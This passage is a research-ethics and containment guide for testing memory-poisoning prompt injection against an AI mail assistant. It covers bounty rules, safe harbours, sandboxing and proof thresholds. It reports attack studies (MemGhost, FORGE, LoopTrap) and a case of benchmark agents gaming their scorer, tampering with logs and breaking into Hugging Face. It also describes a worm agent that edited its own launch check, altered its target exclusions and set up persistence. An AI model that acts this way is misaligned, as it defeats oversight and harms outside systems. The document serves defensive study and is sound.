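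A breach of contract can still become a criminal matter. If a company clearly withdraws permission in writing, and the researcher receives and understands the message, the department treats any later access as unauthorised. A team that gets such a letter should stop and not open a new account under another name.

*Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), a Stanford HAI policy brief by Kevin Klyman, Shayne Longpre and colleagues, reports that AI companies often obstruct safety research by imposing restrictive terms or suspending researchers who report flaws. A suspended team cannot repeat its experiment to answer a reviewer, and in a memory study it may also lose the only means of deleting the note it planted. The team should therefore keep its records outside the service and remove each note as soon as the test is over.

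### The rules at four AI companies

Bug-bounty rules can override a company's ordinary terms for approved research. OpenAI states in a 2024 version of its security bounty rules that the bounty policy takes precedence where its agreements conflict. The company's newer bounty for AI abuse and safety risks follows the same rules with some additions, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*.

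| Company | Permitted accounts | Other people's data | Heavy or automated testing | Prompt injection and memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The researcher's own, unless OpenAI authorises others | Stop, report and delete all copies | No disruption of systems | Harmful injection qualifies; the safety bounty does not name memory |
| Anthropic | The researcher's own, opened with a HackerOne email address | Do not keep it, and report accidental access | No tools that generate substantial traffic | Model responses do not qualify; the rules name neither flaw |
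| Google | The researcher's own | Do not try to access it | No disruption of other users | Harmful injection qualifies, and so does persistent manipulation |
| Microsoft | A personal test account, for consumer Copilot | Stop, notify Microsoft, delete it and do not share it | No effect on other customers or infrastructure | Microsoft has accepted Copilot reports involving memory |

The companies largely agree about accounts and other people's data, and their rules would not let the team test its attack on a stranger. The companies disagree more about whether a memory flaw counts as a security problem.

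The safety bounty that OpenAI (2026) launched in March covers attacks in which an attacker's text reliably hijacks a victim's agent and makes it do something harmful or leak sensitive information. The mail assistant's diverted message seems to qualify, but a false note that never affects anything probably does not. The behaviour must also be reproducible at least half the time, which is hard to achieve for an attack with several steps. If the assistant saves the false address in 70% of attempts and, once saved, uses it in 60% of later sessions, the whole attack works only 42% of the time.

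Anthropic's May 2026 rules limit its public bounty to flaws in its infrastructure and code, and exclude problems with "model content and responses". A team could argue that a memory store that accepts a stranger's note is badly built, but Anthropic could reply that the model made a poor decision about what to save. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated in February 2025, also excludes red-teaming and adversarial testing of its models. The team should ask before testing, using the address Anthropic provides for such questions. Anthropic's separate *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* pays up to $35,000 for general methods of defeating the model's safeguards, but it is little use for this study because it concerns biological threats and requires participants to sign a non-disclosure agreement.

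Google comes closest to naming memory poisoning. Its bug bounty programme has a category called "context manipulation", which covers persistent manipulation of an AI environment with little action by the user, according to Briefly's *Google will pay you up to $30,000 in rewards to find bugs*. OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* reports that an injection that summarises someone's email and sends the summary to an attacker also qualifies.

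Microsoft's Copilot bounty covers consumer versions of the assistant. Microsoft also ran a bounty for the workplace version, Microsoft 365 Copilot, from 17 February to 18 March 2026, but only participants in a hacking event could enter. Microsoft does act on reports about both versions. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* describes flaws in the two, including some that involve memory and persistence, which Microsoft has patched and assigned CVE numbers.

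A safe harbour may cover research on a flaw that does not qualify for a reward. OpenAI's security rules exclude most model problems from payment but extend safe harbour to research on them if the researcher follows the policy. A team should therefore check the scope of the bounty and the terms of the safe harbour separately.

### HackerOne's safe harbour for AI research

Companies word their safe harbour promises differently, and a researcher may need a lawyer to compare them. In January, HackerOne (2026) published a standard version for AI, the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor. It complements an older statement for conventional software, and companies can adopt either or both. The AI version covers work such as probing a model's behaviour or bypassing its safeguards, even when this would not count as traditional security research.

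A company that adopts a safe harbour promises to treat good-faith AI research as authorised and not to take legal action over it. It also grants a limited exemption from terms of service that would forbid the work, and agrees to support the researcher if a third party brings a claim over authorised research. These commitments address both anti-hacking law, where authorisation is the central issue, and the contract. They do not extend the list of products open to testing, so a researcher still has to check that list.

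HackerOne's guidance also says that a company should not decide on its own whether research was in good faith, and should not withdraw protection afterwards. Many companies have kept more control. Anthropic's safe harbour applies if Anthropic, "in our sole determination", finds that the researcher made a good-faith effort to follow its policy. The AI safe harbour field is blank in the May 2026 version of HackerOne's record of that policy, so a researcher should not assume that Anthropic has adopted the AI safe harbour.

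The HackerOne promise covers only AI systems that the adopting company owns or controls, because a company can waive its own right to sue and permit the use of its own computers, but cannot waive another company's rights. GitHub, the code-hosting company, states in its bounty terms that it "cannot bind any third party", which may still sue or call the police. If one does, GitHub will make it known that the researcher followed its policy, which could help in court but would not stop the case.

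### The argument for wider protection

Longpre and colleagues think voluntary promises have left too much AI research unprotected. They reviewed the policies of seven leading AI developers and found that none offered comprehensive protection to outside evaluators. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed their March 2024 open letter calling for a safe harbour. They argue that without outside testing, companies "grade their own homework", and nobody else can check the results because the companies do not release reproducible evaluations.

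Longpre and colleagues point out that companies hosting AI have unusual control over who can study it. An outsider generally needs an account to see what a model produces, and the company can close that account. Conventional security researchers have company safe harbours, established disclosure customs and the Justice Department's policy on good-faith security research. Researchers who study whether a model is safe or trustworthy have had much less protection. Longpre and colleagues therefore want developers to protect good-faith adversarial testing and policymakers to make this a priority.

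Companies set limits partly because researchers' traffic can disrupt a service and their tests can expose customers' data. A company may also be unable to tell from its logs whether someone is a careful researcher or a criminal claiming to be one. OpenAI adds that problems with model behaviour are often not "individual, discrete bugs" and may take substantial research to fix.

The first two reasons support rules about accounts, data and traffic. Longpre and colleagues could accept such rules, since they ask for protection only for good-faith work. Because researchers are hard to recognise, there is also a case for some form of registration, such as the special email addresses Anthropic requires. OpenAI's point explains why the company might not pay for every report, but it is a poor reason to threaten the person who sends one. OpenAI seems to agree, since it has its own safe harbour for model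 research.

The review appeared before HackerOne's AI safe harbour and OpenAI's safety bounty, so its count of seven developers may be out of date. The problem it describes remains, because each promise still depends on one company's decision and covers only that company's systems.

### One assistant, four owners

Suppose four companies provide the services behind the mail assistant. One runs the mailbox, another makes the agent software, a third supplies the model and a fourth hosts the database where the agent stores its notes. The agent company has adopted HackerOne's AI safe harbour and listed the assistant as open to testing. The team has its own accounts with the mail and agent companies but no relationship with the other two.

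The test begins when the team sends a deceptive email from one of its mailboxes to another. The agent company's promise does not bind the mail company. The team owns both mailboxes and the email deceives no person, so a hacking charge seems unlikely. But an automatic filter may treat the message as phishing and close the accounts. The team needs to read the mail company's terms and, if they forbid such messages, get the company's permission.

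The agent then passes the email to the model through the agent company's account with the model company, so the hostile text appears to come from the agent company. If the model company objects, it may suspend that account, and every customer of the assistant could lose service. The agent company should check its contract and, where necessary, get the model company's written agreement before the test starts.

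Next, the agent writes the false address into the database. The agent company may have more authority here, because it probably controls its own section of the database even though it does not own the machines. The safe harbour covers systems the agent company controls, so the company can reasonably permit one harmless note in the team's own records. Only the database company can authorise the team to test whether a note can cross into another database customer's section, because that would test the database company's security.

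A researcher relying on the agent company's HackerOne badge therefore still lacks permission from the mail company and the model company, and also from the database company if the test goes beyond the agent company's own records. Similarly, OpenAI's safety bounty requires researchers to obey the terms of any third party involved in tests that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting agents to outside tools.

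The team could write to all three companies and wait for permission, or it could remove some of them from the experiment. With the agent company's help, it could run the same agent software with a mail server and a database on its own machines, and call the model through its own account if the model company's rules allow the test. It would then need only the model company's permission, and it would not need that if it used a model it could run itself.

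## Building and containing the test environment

A team that runs the agent, the mail server and the memory store on its own machines becomes responsible for keeping hostile messages away from everyone else. The memory study by Zhang and colleagues, published in July 2026, is a useful model for building such an environment. It tests MemGhost, an automated attack in which a stranger sends an agent a single email and never sees how the agent responds.

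### Real software and substitute services

The team first installs the agent software that users run, because an imitation might save notes that the real product would ignore. They also record the version and settings. Zhang and colleagues ran three personal agents, OpenClaw, Hermes and NanoClaw. For Claude, they built their own agent with the Claude Code SDK, Anthropic's toolkit for making agents, because Anthropic restricts the use of subscription logins in outside agent programs. Their Claude results therefore describe an agent that no ordinary user had installed.

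To develop the attack, they also wrote a simplified agent that was cheaper and faster to run. Attacks that scored well on it usually did well on the full software too (the correlation was 0.84). The mail-assistant team could likewise use an imitation for trial and error and the real software for its results.

A broken installation can easily look like a secure one. If the assistant cannot open its inbox, it will never read a hostile email, and the team may conclude that it resisted the attack. Before the first attack, the team should ask the assistant to summarise some ordinary mail, save a harmless fact and recall that fact in a new session.

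Next, the team replaces each outside service with one it hosts itself. Zhang and colleagues used Mailpit, an email testing program, as their local mail server. Hosting mail locally keeps hostile messages off a real provider's network, where they might reach a stranger or set off a phishing alarm. The mail assistant may also use a calendar, a contact list, a web search service and an online memory database. The team should list all of these and anything else the software contacts unprompted, such as a server for updates or error reports. If the team misses one, its network log will show an attempt to reach an unfamiliar address.

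A substitute lacks some features of the service it replaces. Mailpit, for example, does not filter spam as a large mail provider would, and Zhang and colleagues start their test after the hostile email has reached the inbox. Their success rates therefore measure how often an attack works once the email has been delivered.

Replacing a service can also leave the old one running. Zhang and colleagues switched off the agents' own memory files before testing Mem0, a separate memory database. Otherwise, an agent might have saved the false note in a file, and the researchers might have thought it was stored in Mem0.

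### Invented people and blocked exits

The team then fills the environment with invented people and data, so that a leak exposes no real correspondence. Each inbox in the MemGhost study mixed harmless emails with one hostile email. The harmless emails make the test more realistic, since an agent that finds only the hostile email has nothing else to attend to.

Invented addresses need care because a made-up domain may belong to someone. Internet standards reserve a few domains, such as example.com, for examples, and a local mail server can accept messages to them without sending anything out. To catch real data that got in by mistake, the team can search the finished mailbox and the logs for its members' real names, addresses and passwords.

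The team should then block every outgoing connection except the few it needs, such as the one to the model's provider. Researchers often run agents in containers, which separate a program's files from the rest of the machine, but a container with default settings can still connect to the internet. The team should set the blocking rules on the host machine, because an agent that can run commands might change rules inside its own container.

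The team should test the block before it sends any hostile email. From inside the container, the team can try to contact an outside server it owns and email one of its own outside mailboxes. If the server logs a visit or the message arrives, the block has failed, and the team has found this out without harming anyone.

### Recording memory and starting again

The team also needs a record of every write to memory. Zhang and colleagues logged the full sequence of model messages and tool calls, the reply the user would see and every change to the agent's stored memory. The reply alone is poor evidence, because a successful attack leaves no sign of the false memory there. In one set of tests with MiniMax-M2.5, the agent saved the false memory in 98.2% of cases, but its reply left out any sign of it in only 21.4%.

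Researchers can simply copy the memory store before and after each session and compare the copies. If the comparison shows an entry that no logged write explains, the log is incomplete. If the comparison shows no write but the assistant later uses the false address, the assistant must have found it somewhere else, such as in an old transcript.

The team restores a clean copy of the test environment between runs. Zhang and colleagues began each run from a clean template, so a false memory from one case could not affect the next. Li and colleagues found that deleted notes can survive in a transcript, so the copy has to include transcripts and mailboxes as well as memory files.

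The timing of the reset also matters, because each case needs at least two sessions and resetting between them would erase the note. The team should keep the memory between sessions but start a new conversation, since the old one would still contain the hostile email. They should also remove that email from the inbox so that the assistant cannot read it again.

An incomplete reset can be hard to notice. In *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, Erdem (2026) had four language models attack a deliberately vulnerable server 100 times each. Erdem rebuilt the server for each batch of runs but did not clear one attack tool's cache of earlier findings, so 398 of the 400 runs reused information from a previous run. Erdem estimates that this shortened one step by 5 to 30 seconds and did not change the number of steps, so it had little effect on the results. In a memory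 study, leftover information could produce the effect that the researchers are trying to measure.

The team can detect this by including some runs with no hostile email. If the false address turns up in one of them, something has survived the reset.

### What the MemGhost study measured

Zhang and colleagues started with 200 candidate cases covering harm to health and safety, financial loss, false information, weakened cybersecurity and disrupted work. For each, they put the false memory directly into OpenClaw, running GPT-5.4, and later made a request that the memory might influence. They kept the 108 cases in which the agent then behaved as an attacker would want. They used 52 of these to develop the attack and held back the other 56 for the final test, so the attack could not score well merely by repeating what had worked during development.

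An attack counted as a success only if the agent saved the false memory, did not reveal this in its reply, and behaved differently in a later session because of the memory. The researchers tested agents both in the background, where the agent checks the inbox on a schedule, and in the foreground, where a user asks for a summary and reads the reply.

| Agent and model | Background | Foreground |
|---|---|---|
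| OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 | 87.5% (49 of 56) | 75.0% (42 of 56) |
| Claude Code SDK with Sonnet 4.6 | 71.4% (40 of 56) | 48.2% (27 of 56) |

The foreground rates are lower for GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6 for different reasons. GPT-5.4 saved the false memory almost as often as in the background, but its replies revealed the attack more often. Sonnet 4.6 saved the memory less often, in 51.8% of cases compared with 73.2% in the background. A study that recorded only the final success rate would have missed this difference, which matters to a developer deciding what to repair.

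The rates also depend on how the researchers chose their cases, because they had already discarded 92 candidates in which a planted memory did not have the intended effect on OpenClaw with GPT-5.4. The 87.5% therefore measures how often one email could plant a memory already known to work on that agent and model, not how often an arbitrary false memory would succeed. This filtering is reasonable in a study of delivery, since a failure then gives information about the email, but readers need to know about it.

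In a further test, the user asked the agent to report what it had checked and what actions it had taken. OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 still saved the false memory in 67.9% of cases, but the complete attack succeeded in only 1.8%, mostly because the agent's replies exposed it. The researchers could see the memory changes because they also recorded the memory store.

### FORGE's offline research agents

An email test can replace the whole mail service, but the web is much harder to replace. In *FORGE*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied whether a few false documents could steer the long reports that deep research agents write after several rounds of web searches. Publishing the documents online would have exposed real readers and search engines to them.

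The researchers installed three research agents on their own machines. A commercial service returned real documents for each search, and the researchers then added false ones to the results. They ranked the combined set and passed the agent only as many documents as the search had returned, so a false document had to displace a real one. In tests on 25 questions with five false documents available, 26.4% of the claims in the final reports, weighted by type, matched the planted story.

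Pan and colleagues describe their experiments as "strictly offline", but their agents sent queries to a search service and used commercial models from OpenAI. More accurately, they read from live services but kept every alteration on their own machines, changing no web page or search index and attacking no commercial research product.

The mail-assistant team could use the same approach if its assistant needs web search. It could also save the search results once and replay them in every run, which would stop the queries and make the runs easier to compare. But the saved results would cover only the searches the team had anticipated, and a research agent comes up with new ones as it works. Pan and colleagues also leave out factors such as a website's reputation and a search engine's spam filters, and treat their web results as an upper bound.

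### The commercial model is still live

Most controlled tests still call a commercial model, even if the mailbox and the memory are local, and the number of calls grows quickly. If the team runs 50 cases five times, with two sessions in each run and about ten model calls per session, it will make about 5,000 calls. The team pays for these calls, but when the service is already overloaded, they still take capacity from other customers.

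During a capacity shortage at Anthropic, 91 of the 1,135 calls to Claude in Erdem's study returned an overload error, which cut short 39 of the 100 Claude runs. An early draft counted these errors as Claude refusing to carry out the attack, but a later audit of the logs showed that the model had not refused at all. Researchers should log the provider's exact error messages and, after an overload error, pause the tests instead of retrying immediately.

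A separate audit of the program that ran the attacks found that its calls to Claude omitted the temperature setting, which controls the randomness of a model's output. Erdem had meant to run every model at 0.3, but Claude ran at Anthropic's default of 1.0. A clean local environment does not prevent this kind of error, because the hosted service sets the default.

Some attacks aim to increase the computing an agent uses. *LoopTrap* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks that make an agent believe its task is unfinished. Across eight models, the agents took 3.57 times as many steps on average, and up to 25 times as many. The researchers used simulated tools, so the extra steps did not flood real websites with requests. The team should limit the number of steps in each run and set a spending limit in its account with the provider, where the agent cannot change it.

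The provider's usage rules still apply, and a chat subscription may permit different uses than an API account does. Erdem states that the study complied with each provider's terms for security research. Readers could check such a statement more easily if papers also named the policy, its date and the account type. The team should save a copy of the terms on the day it starts, because providers revise them.

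The team can avoid most of these issues by developing the test with an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. One of Erdem's four models ran locally. The team could then use the commercial model only for the final measurements. A study of the memory software may not need the commercial model at all, but a result about one company's model requires testing that model.

### The Hugging Face break-in

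So far, the main danger has been that messages or data slip out by accident. A capable agent can also look for a way out while pursuing its task.

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of cybersecurity skills. About 1,200 agents worked in separate sandboxes, closed environments meant to isolate each one. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that within four hours the agents had developed a way to cheat on any task. They then worked together for days to get the scoring system to accept their cheats, and tried to tamper with logs.

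The agents coordinated on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* puts the total at more than 70,000 messages. About 700 of the agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a separate company that runs a platform for sharing AI models and data.

According to The Decoder's summary, OpenAI said its agents had broken in on their own to steal the benchmark's solutions. The investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. A test designer who moved the answers somewhere safer would address the first motive, but an agent trying to understand the scorer could still have a reason to leave its sandbox.

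METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, led the investigation. Two METR employees and Greenblatt, who works for the safety group Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI, according to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which reproduces the opening of METR's report. They state that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. They were outsiders, but they depended on OpenAI for access. They found that 7% of the transcripts they examined were spoofed, so a record that the agents could alter was not reliable evidence of what the agents had done.

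After the incident, METR urged AI companies to log agent misbehaviour systematically and to let independent researchers investigate the most serious cases. The Decoder reports that METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". On 16 November, California sued the company, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the attack foreseeable (Los Angeles Times, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*).

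The lawsuit's claims are allegations, but OpenAI could not consent on behalf of Hugging Face. The experiment became an attack on a live system, though nobody had intended to run it on one.

### A worm in a closed network

In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) tested a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another. It used a language model to plan a different attack for each machine it encountered. They expected it to try to spread and released it in a closed network of 33 virtual machines (simulated computers), each with at least one planted flaw. In 15 seven-day runs, it copied itself to an average of 20.4 machines.

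The researchers placed every essential control outside the worm's reach. The worm was meant to gain full control of the virtual machines, so it could have disabled a firewall or an off switch inside them. The controls instead ran on the host computers underneath. The researchers used four layers of protection:

- A firewall on the host blocked all traffic leaving the virtual machines unless a rule permitted it.
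- Software downloads came from a local store of saved files, so the worm seemed to have internet access without having any.
- The host servers could not open connections to the internet either.
- A launch check stopped the worm from starting outside the test network, in case a researcher ran it on an ordinary computer by mistake.

An automatic monitor also checked an important network setting every minute and restored it if it had changed. The model ran on the researchers' own hardware, so no commercial provider took part.

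Keeping controls out of the agent's reach proved sound. The worm's code listed machines it was not supposed to attack, and the agent sometimes removed its next target from the list. At other times, when a machine's launch check stopped a new copy from starting, the agent edited the check. Guan and colleagues had not relied on either measure to contain the worm, and they observed no escape.

In two runs, the agent also set up persistence, meaning that it arranged for its program to restart after someone stopped it. It used the machine's standard service manager in one run and a scheduled task in the other. The researchers had not asked for or rewarded this, and they removed both arrangements.

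In another run, the researchers accidentally packaged a file of administrator passwords with the worm, which shared them among its copies and spread much faster. After 80 hours, they stopped the copies by hand but missed one that still had the passwords, and the worm spread through the network again. The passwords worked only on the virtual machines, so the mistake did no harm outside them. The researchers left that run out of their main results.

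The researchers also did not trust the worm's logs, because it could rewrite the code that produced them. After each run, a separate program logged in to every machine and looked for signs of the worm. A later review of the containment found that a compromised machine could have sent one-way messages to a few services on its host. This would not have given the worm a normal connection, but the review was worthwhile because it found a gap that four layers of protection had left.

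Guan and colleagues recommend that experts review the containment of such experiments separately from the science. Most studies of a mail assistant do not need a network as elaborate as theirs. The right level of containment depends mainly on what the agent can do. If it can only read mail and save notes, a container with a tested network block may be enough. If it can run commands or write programs, a virtual machine is safer, because containers share the core of the host's operating system and a flaw in that core could let the agent escape.

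### A checklist for the run

Before starting, the team should be able to confirm each of these points:

- The environment permits outgoing connections only to named addresses, and the agent cannot change the rule. If several agents run at once, they cannot reach each other unless the experiment requires it.
- Every password and access key was made for this test, works only inside it and expires soon after it ends. The team has searched the agent's files for any others.
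- Each command, each run and the whole experiment have time limits, and the account has a spending limit. Erdem, for example, allowed 25 steps per run and 300 seconds per command.
- A named person is watching, has the authority to stop the test and can do so without help from the agent.
- The team has written down what will make it stop, and has practised stopping.
- The team has a list of outsiders to contact if something escapes.

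One person can follow a few mail assistants, but could not have read 70,000 messages between 1,200 agents. For a larger test, the person watching needs automatic alerts from outside the agents' environment, and the test should pause if the alerts stop working. A team running experiments overnight should either schedule someone to watch them or limit each run tightly enough that it ends on its own.

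Some warning signs call only for a pause. If the mail software tries to contact an update server, for instance, the team can identify the address, confirm that the block worked and continue. Other signs should end the run. These include an attempt to change the logs or limits, the use of a password that the team did not supply, a process that restarts after someone stops it, and any message that reaches the outside world.

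When shutting down a test, the team should cut the network connection first, because if it stops programs one at a time, any it misses could spread. It should then cancel the access keys, freeze the machines and save a copy for investigation. Before reusing the hardware, it should erase the machines and rebuild them from a clean copy, because a scheduled task could otherwise restart the agent days later.

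If something has escaped the test environment, the team should contact whoever can limit the harm, without waiting to understand the whole incident. For a stray email, that means the recipient and their mail provider. If an agent has reached another company's system, the team should contact that company's security staff, and also the model's provider if the provider's service was involved. The message should give the time, the addresses involved, what the agent sent or changed, and how to recognise and remove it. The team should also tell its own institution, but telling the university's lawyers must not delay a warning to someone whose system may still contain the agent's files.

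## Using no more capability than the proof needs

Containment limits how far a mistake can spread. A team can also make mistakes less serious by giving its test less power. Minimal capability means the least access, tooling, payload, scale and duration needed to demonstrate a flaw. That minimum depends on the claim, so the team should write down its claim before designing the attack. Proving that a stranger's email can leave a lasting false note in an assistant's memory takes much less capability than proving that a stranger can steal the user's mail.

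### Six limits

A test can be modest in one respect and excessive in another. For example, planting a harmless note in 10,000 accounts uses a small payload on a very large scale. The team therefore needs separate limits on access, tools, payload, data, scale and time.

The researchers should use only the access the threat model gives the attacker, here a stranger who can only send email. They can easily give themselves more without noticing, for example by switching off permission prompts during setup and forgetting to switch them back on. In their study of the coding agents Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, Li and colleagues guarded against this by testing each permission mode separately. With approvals bypassed, all three agents could rewrite their own settings files. In a stricter mode that still allowed edits, only Gemini CLI could.

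The team may need only a mail program and one email written by hand to show that a product saves one false note. Software that generates and improves hostile emails is useful for studying attacks in general, but unnecessary for this proof. Researchers also add capabilities to tools for convenience. For example, a researcher might add a list of recipients to avoid typing addresses, and the script could then attack anyone on that list. The team can prevent this by writing its own test addresses into the program and making it reject all others.

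The payload should be an inert marker. For the mail assistant, this could be the name of an invented meeting room, which the false note describes as a colleague's favourite. The name should be unusual enough that the assistant would never produce it by chance. A random string of letters would be even more distinctive, but the assistant might not save it. Even an invented name is not inert if the assistant uses it in a way that has real effects, such as inviting a whole department to a meeting in the imaginary room. A trial on a private copy should reveal such effects before the team uses the hosted product.

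The test should use only invented data, and the team should record only what its proof requires. Logs often contain more than that. A program meant to save one reply may also save the contact list, the access keys and everything else in the assistant's context window, so the team should read its first log in full before it collects hundreds.

Two accounts are usually enough, one to send the email and one to receive it. Requests are harder to count because software makes some of them automatically. Li and colleagues used a relay program that retried failed requests, so their log showed several entries for one intended request. A single action can also use many tokens, the word fragments in which providers measure text. When a second model checked an action in Claude Code, the check used between 30,000 and 180,000 input tokens. The provider's usage page is therefore a better guide to the load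 than the number of runs someone started.

The last limit is duration. A memory test begins when the team sends the email and ends when the note is gone, which may be long after the researchers have stopped working. Background tasks may also continue after the agent says they have stopped, as happened with Claude Code in all five of Li and colleagues' runs. A team should check for the process itself and cancel any scheduled sessions before leaving.

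### Testing a permission check without trying to fool it

*Ring-0 by Default*, which Li and colleagues published in October 2026, is a good example of restraint. Some coding agents use a second model to approve or block risky actions. The researchers chose not to test what wording makes this permission monitor approve something dangerous, which an attacker would want to know. They instead studied what happens when the monitor breaks and what information it receives.

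The researchers first replaced the monitor's replies with five kinds of failure: a malformed reply, an empty one, an error message, a dropped connection and no reply for 100 seconds. They tried each with Claude Code and Codex CLI. In all ten combinations, the agent's software retried for one to three minutes and then failed closed, meaning that it blocked the action.

They then used a real model as the monitor and sent it harmless actions. Codex CLI's monitor approved all 30. Claude Code's approved 14 out of 15 and refused one involving a harmless test file because it classified the action as irreversible destruction. The researchers also recorded what each monitor read. Both received the text of the proposed action, which the agent writes, and Codex CLI's also received the agent's justification for it.

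So an agent under an attacker's control could send persuasive text to the monitor meant to restrain it. Li and colleagues built no harmful payload and did not search for text that would work, so they did not measure how often someone could fool either monitor. They acknowledge this and rely instead on a general argument that a security check is unreliable if the thing it controls can influence it.

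The experiment is sufficient evidence that the monitor, by design, depends on text from the agent it judges. A vendor could reasonably answer that a monitor may read hostile text and still make the right decision, and the experiment does not refute this. Researchers who wanted to claim that attackers can bypass the monitor would need to show a bypass. They could tell the monitor to forbid something trivial, such as creating a file with a certain name, and test whether text in the action changes its decision. Even this might produce wording that works for dangerous actions, so they should run the test only on a private copy and be careful with the results.

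Li and colleagues stopped early in other experiments too. They showed that an agent could write to its own settings file, but did not show that the agent's software would adopt the change. They planted forged entries containing harmless text in session transcripts and checked only whether the software loaded them as messages from the user. They do not call these weaknesses exploits because, they point out, an attacker would need write access to the user's files to use any of them.

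They also avoided writing attack text when a script was enough. In many runs, a script took the model's place and issued the agent's usual commands, such as writing a file. This showed whether the software would block a command regardless of what led the agent to issue it. On a private copy of the mail assistant, a script could save a harmless note, letting the team study recall and deletion. The team would need a deceptive email only to test whether a stranger can get the assistant to save a note.

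A test that uses little capability still needs to be well designed. Li and colleagues' first forged transcript entry had the wrong format, and all three agents ignored it, but all three loaded it once the format was corrected. If the researchers had stopped after the first attempt, they would have reported a protection that did not exist. A failed test is informative only if the researchers know that the input was valid and that the action they wanted to observe took place.

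### What disclosure policies permit

Many companies' rules for researchers limit, in some form, how much capability they may use. TechInformed's *Cyber agencies push disclosure beyond the reporting inbox* reports that in July 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the National Security Agency and agencies in Japan, the Netherlands and Britain recommended that software makers publish policies that define the scope of testing and the prohibited actions.

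IBM's safe harbour policy (2025) permits exploits only "to the extent necessary to confirm a vulnerability's presence". It forbids using an exploit to compromise or extract data, move into other systems or "establish persistent command line access". This wording is common. CISA's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy Template*, for US government agencies, has nearly the same clause, and so does the .gov domain registry's *Vulnerability disclosure policy*.

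This part of IBM's clause forbids persistent command-line access, which would let an intruder return and run more commands on a computer. It does not forbid all persistence, so it does not rule out every memory test. A note about a meeting room gives the researcher no such access, so it almost certainly does not breach this part of the clause. A note that made a coding agent fetch and follow new commands from the researcher in every session would be much closer to what IBM forbids.

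Other parts of IBM's policy are harder to reconcile with a memory test. Researchers must make every effort to avoid the "destruction or manipulation of data", and they may not use social engineering, such as phishing. Portugal's law raises the same two problems, and the team can make the same reply if it owns both accounts. IBM's wording on data is more helpful than Portugal's because it explicitly allows exploits that are necessary to confirm a flaw, and the team cannot confirm this one without storing a note. The policy does not specify whether deceiving a model counts as social engineering.

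CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy Templates for Reporters* offers stricter model wording. CERT/CC is a US centre that coordinates the handling of security flaws. One clause in the templates forbids exploitation "beyond the minimal amount of testing required to prove that the vulnerability exists". Another says reporters must not use an exploit to "compromise, alter, or exfiltrate data". Taken literally, the second clause forbids even a harmless note, because it alters what the assistant has stored. A company that adopted the clause might not object to a researcher altering their own test data, but the researcher would be relying on the company's good sense. Some policies may also ban persistence outright, without mentioning a command line.

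The team should therefore ask the company before planting a note in the agent's memory. IBM invites researchers to ask when its policy does not address their plans. The team should specify the test account, the note's content, how long the note will remain and how they will remove it. "May we test memory?" is too vague, because a yes could cover almost anything and the company might later deny that it covered this test.

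IBM also requires researchers to stop testing and notify the company once they have established that a flaw exists. They can arguably keep testing long enough to check that a result was not a fluke, but they may not run another hundred attempts to get a precise success rate.

### A ladder of proof

The mail-assistant team can demonstrate its flaw in stages, and stop at the lowest one that supports its claim:

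1. **The note is stored.** The assistant summarises the inbox, and its memory then contains a note that the colleague likes to meet in the imaginary room.
2. **The assistant recalls the note in a new session.** The team has removed the email from the inbox, so the room's name can reach the assistant only from memory.
3. **The note changes a harmless answer.** The user asks where to meet the colleague, and the assistant suggests the imaginary room.
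4. **The note causes damage.** A false address in memory sends private mail to the wrong person.

The first three stages test the three functions of the memory cycle described earlier. Storing the note tests the write function, recalling it tests retrieval, and the changed answer tests whether the model uses what it retrieved.

Storage alone is weak evidence of danger because an assistant may never read the note again. Recall is stronger evidence, but a hosted product may not show researchers which memories it has loaded. They could ask the assistant what it remembers about the colleague, though this question may trigger a memory search that an ordinary request would not, making the flaw look more serious than it is.

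An ordinary request avoids this problem. If the user asks for a meeting place and the assistant suggests the imaginary room, the stranger's text has entered memory, survived into a new session and influenced the answer. The team should also ask the same question in a clean account. If the room's name never appears there, the note is the likely cause.

The third stage is usually enough because the fourth, actual damage, adds little information about memory. A company already knows that its assistant can send email, so damage would mainly confirm that the assistant can use its ordinary tools after reading a false note. To confirm this, the team would have to let a message go to the wrong place, which could count as extracting data under many policies.

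The company might object that its assistant is more careful with email addresses than with room preferences. The objection is fair, because a filter could block a changed address but ignore a changed room preference. The team can answer it without misdirecting any mail. It plants a false address that it owns, opens a new session and asks which address the assistant has for the colleague. If the assistant gives the false one, the team has shown that the flaw affects sensitive facts without going beyond the third stage.

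A harmless answer may not be enough to prove a claim about a protection that operates when the assistant acts. Some assistants, for example, might ask the user to confirm before sending a message to a new address. To test that step, the team has to try to send a message. It should do this on a private copy of the assistant or, with the company's agreement, send a single empty message between its own test accounts.

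Bounty rules can encourage researchers to go further than they need to. OpenAI rewards attacks on agents that lead to something harmful, so a team that stops at an imaginary meeting room might earn nothing. The prospect of payment does not make additional harm necessary, however. The team can submit the harmless demonstration, explain how the same flaw could divert mail, and offer to let the company's engineers test the harmful version on an internal system.

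### How many successes are enough

Language models give varying answers, so one success might be luck. Repeating a live test strengthens the evidence, but it also puts more false notes into someone else's service. The team can calculate how much evidence each repetition adds.

Suppose the attack succeeds with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. The probability that all n trials succeed is pⁿ. The one-sided 95% lower bound on p is the value at which an unbroken run of successes would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

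pⁿ = 0.05, so p = 0.05^(1/n)

If the true rate were below this value, the team would have been quite lucky to see no failures.

| Trials, all successful | Lower bound on the true success rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 37% |
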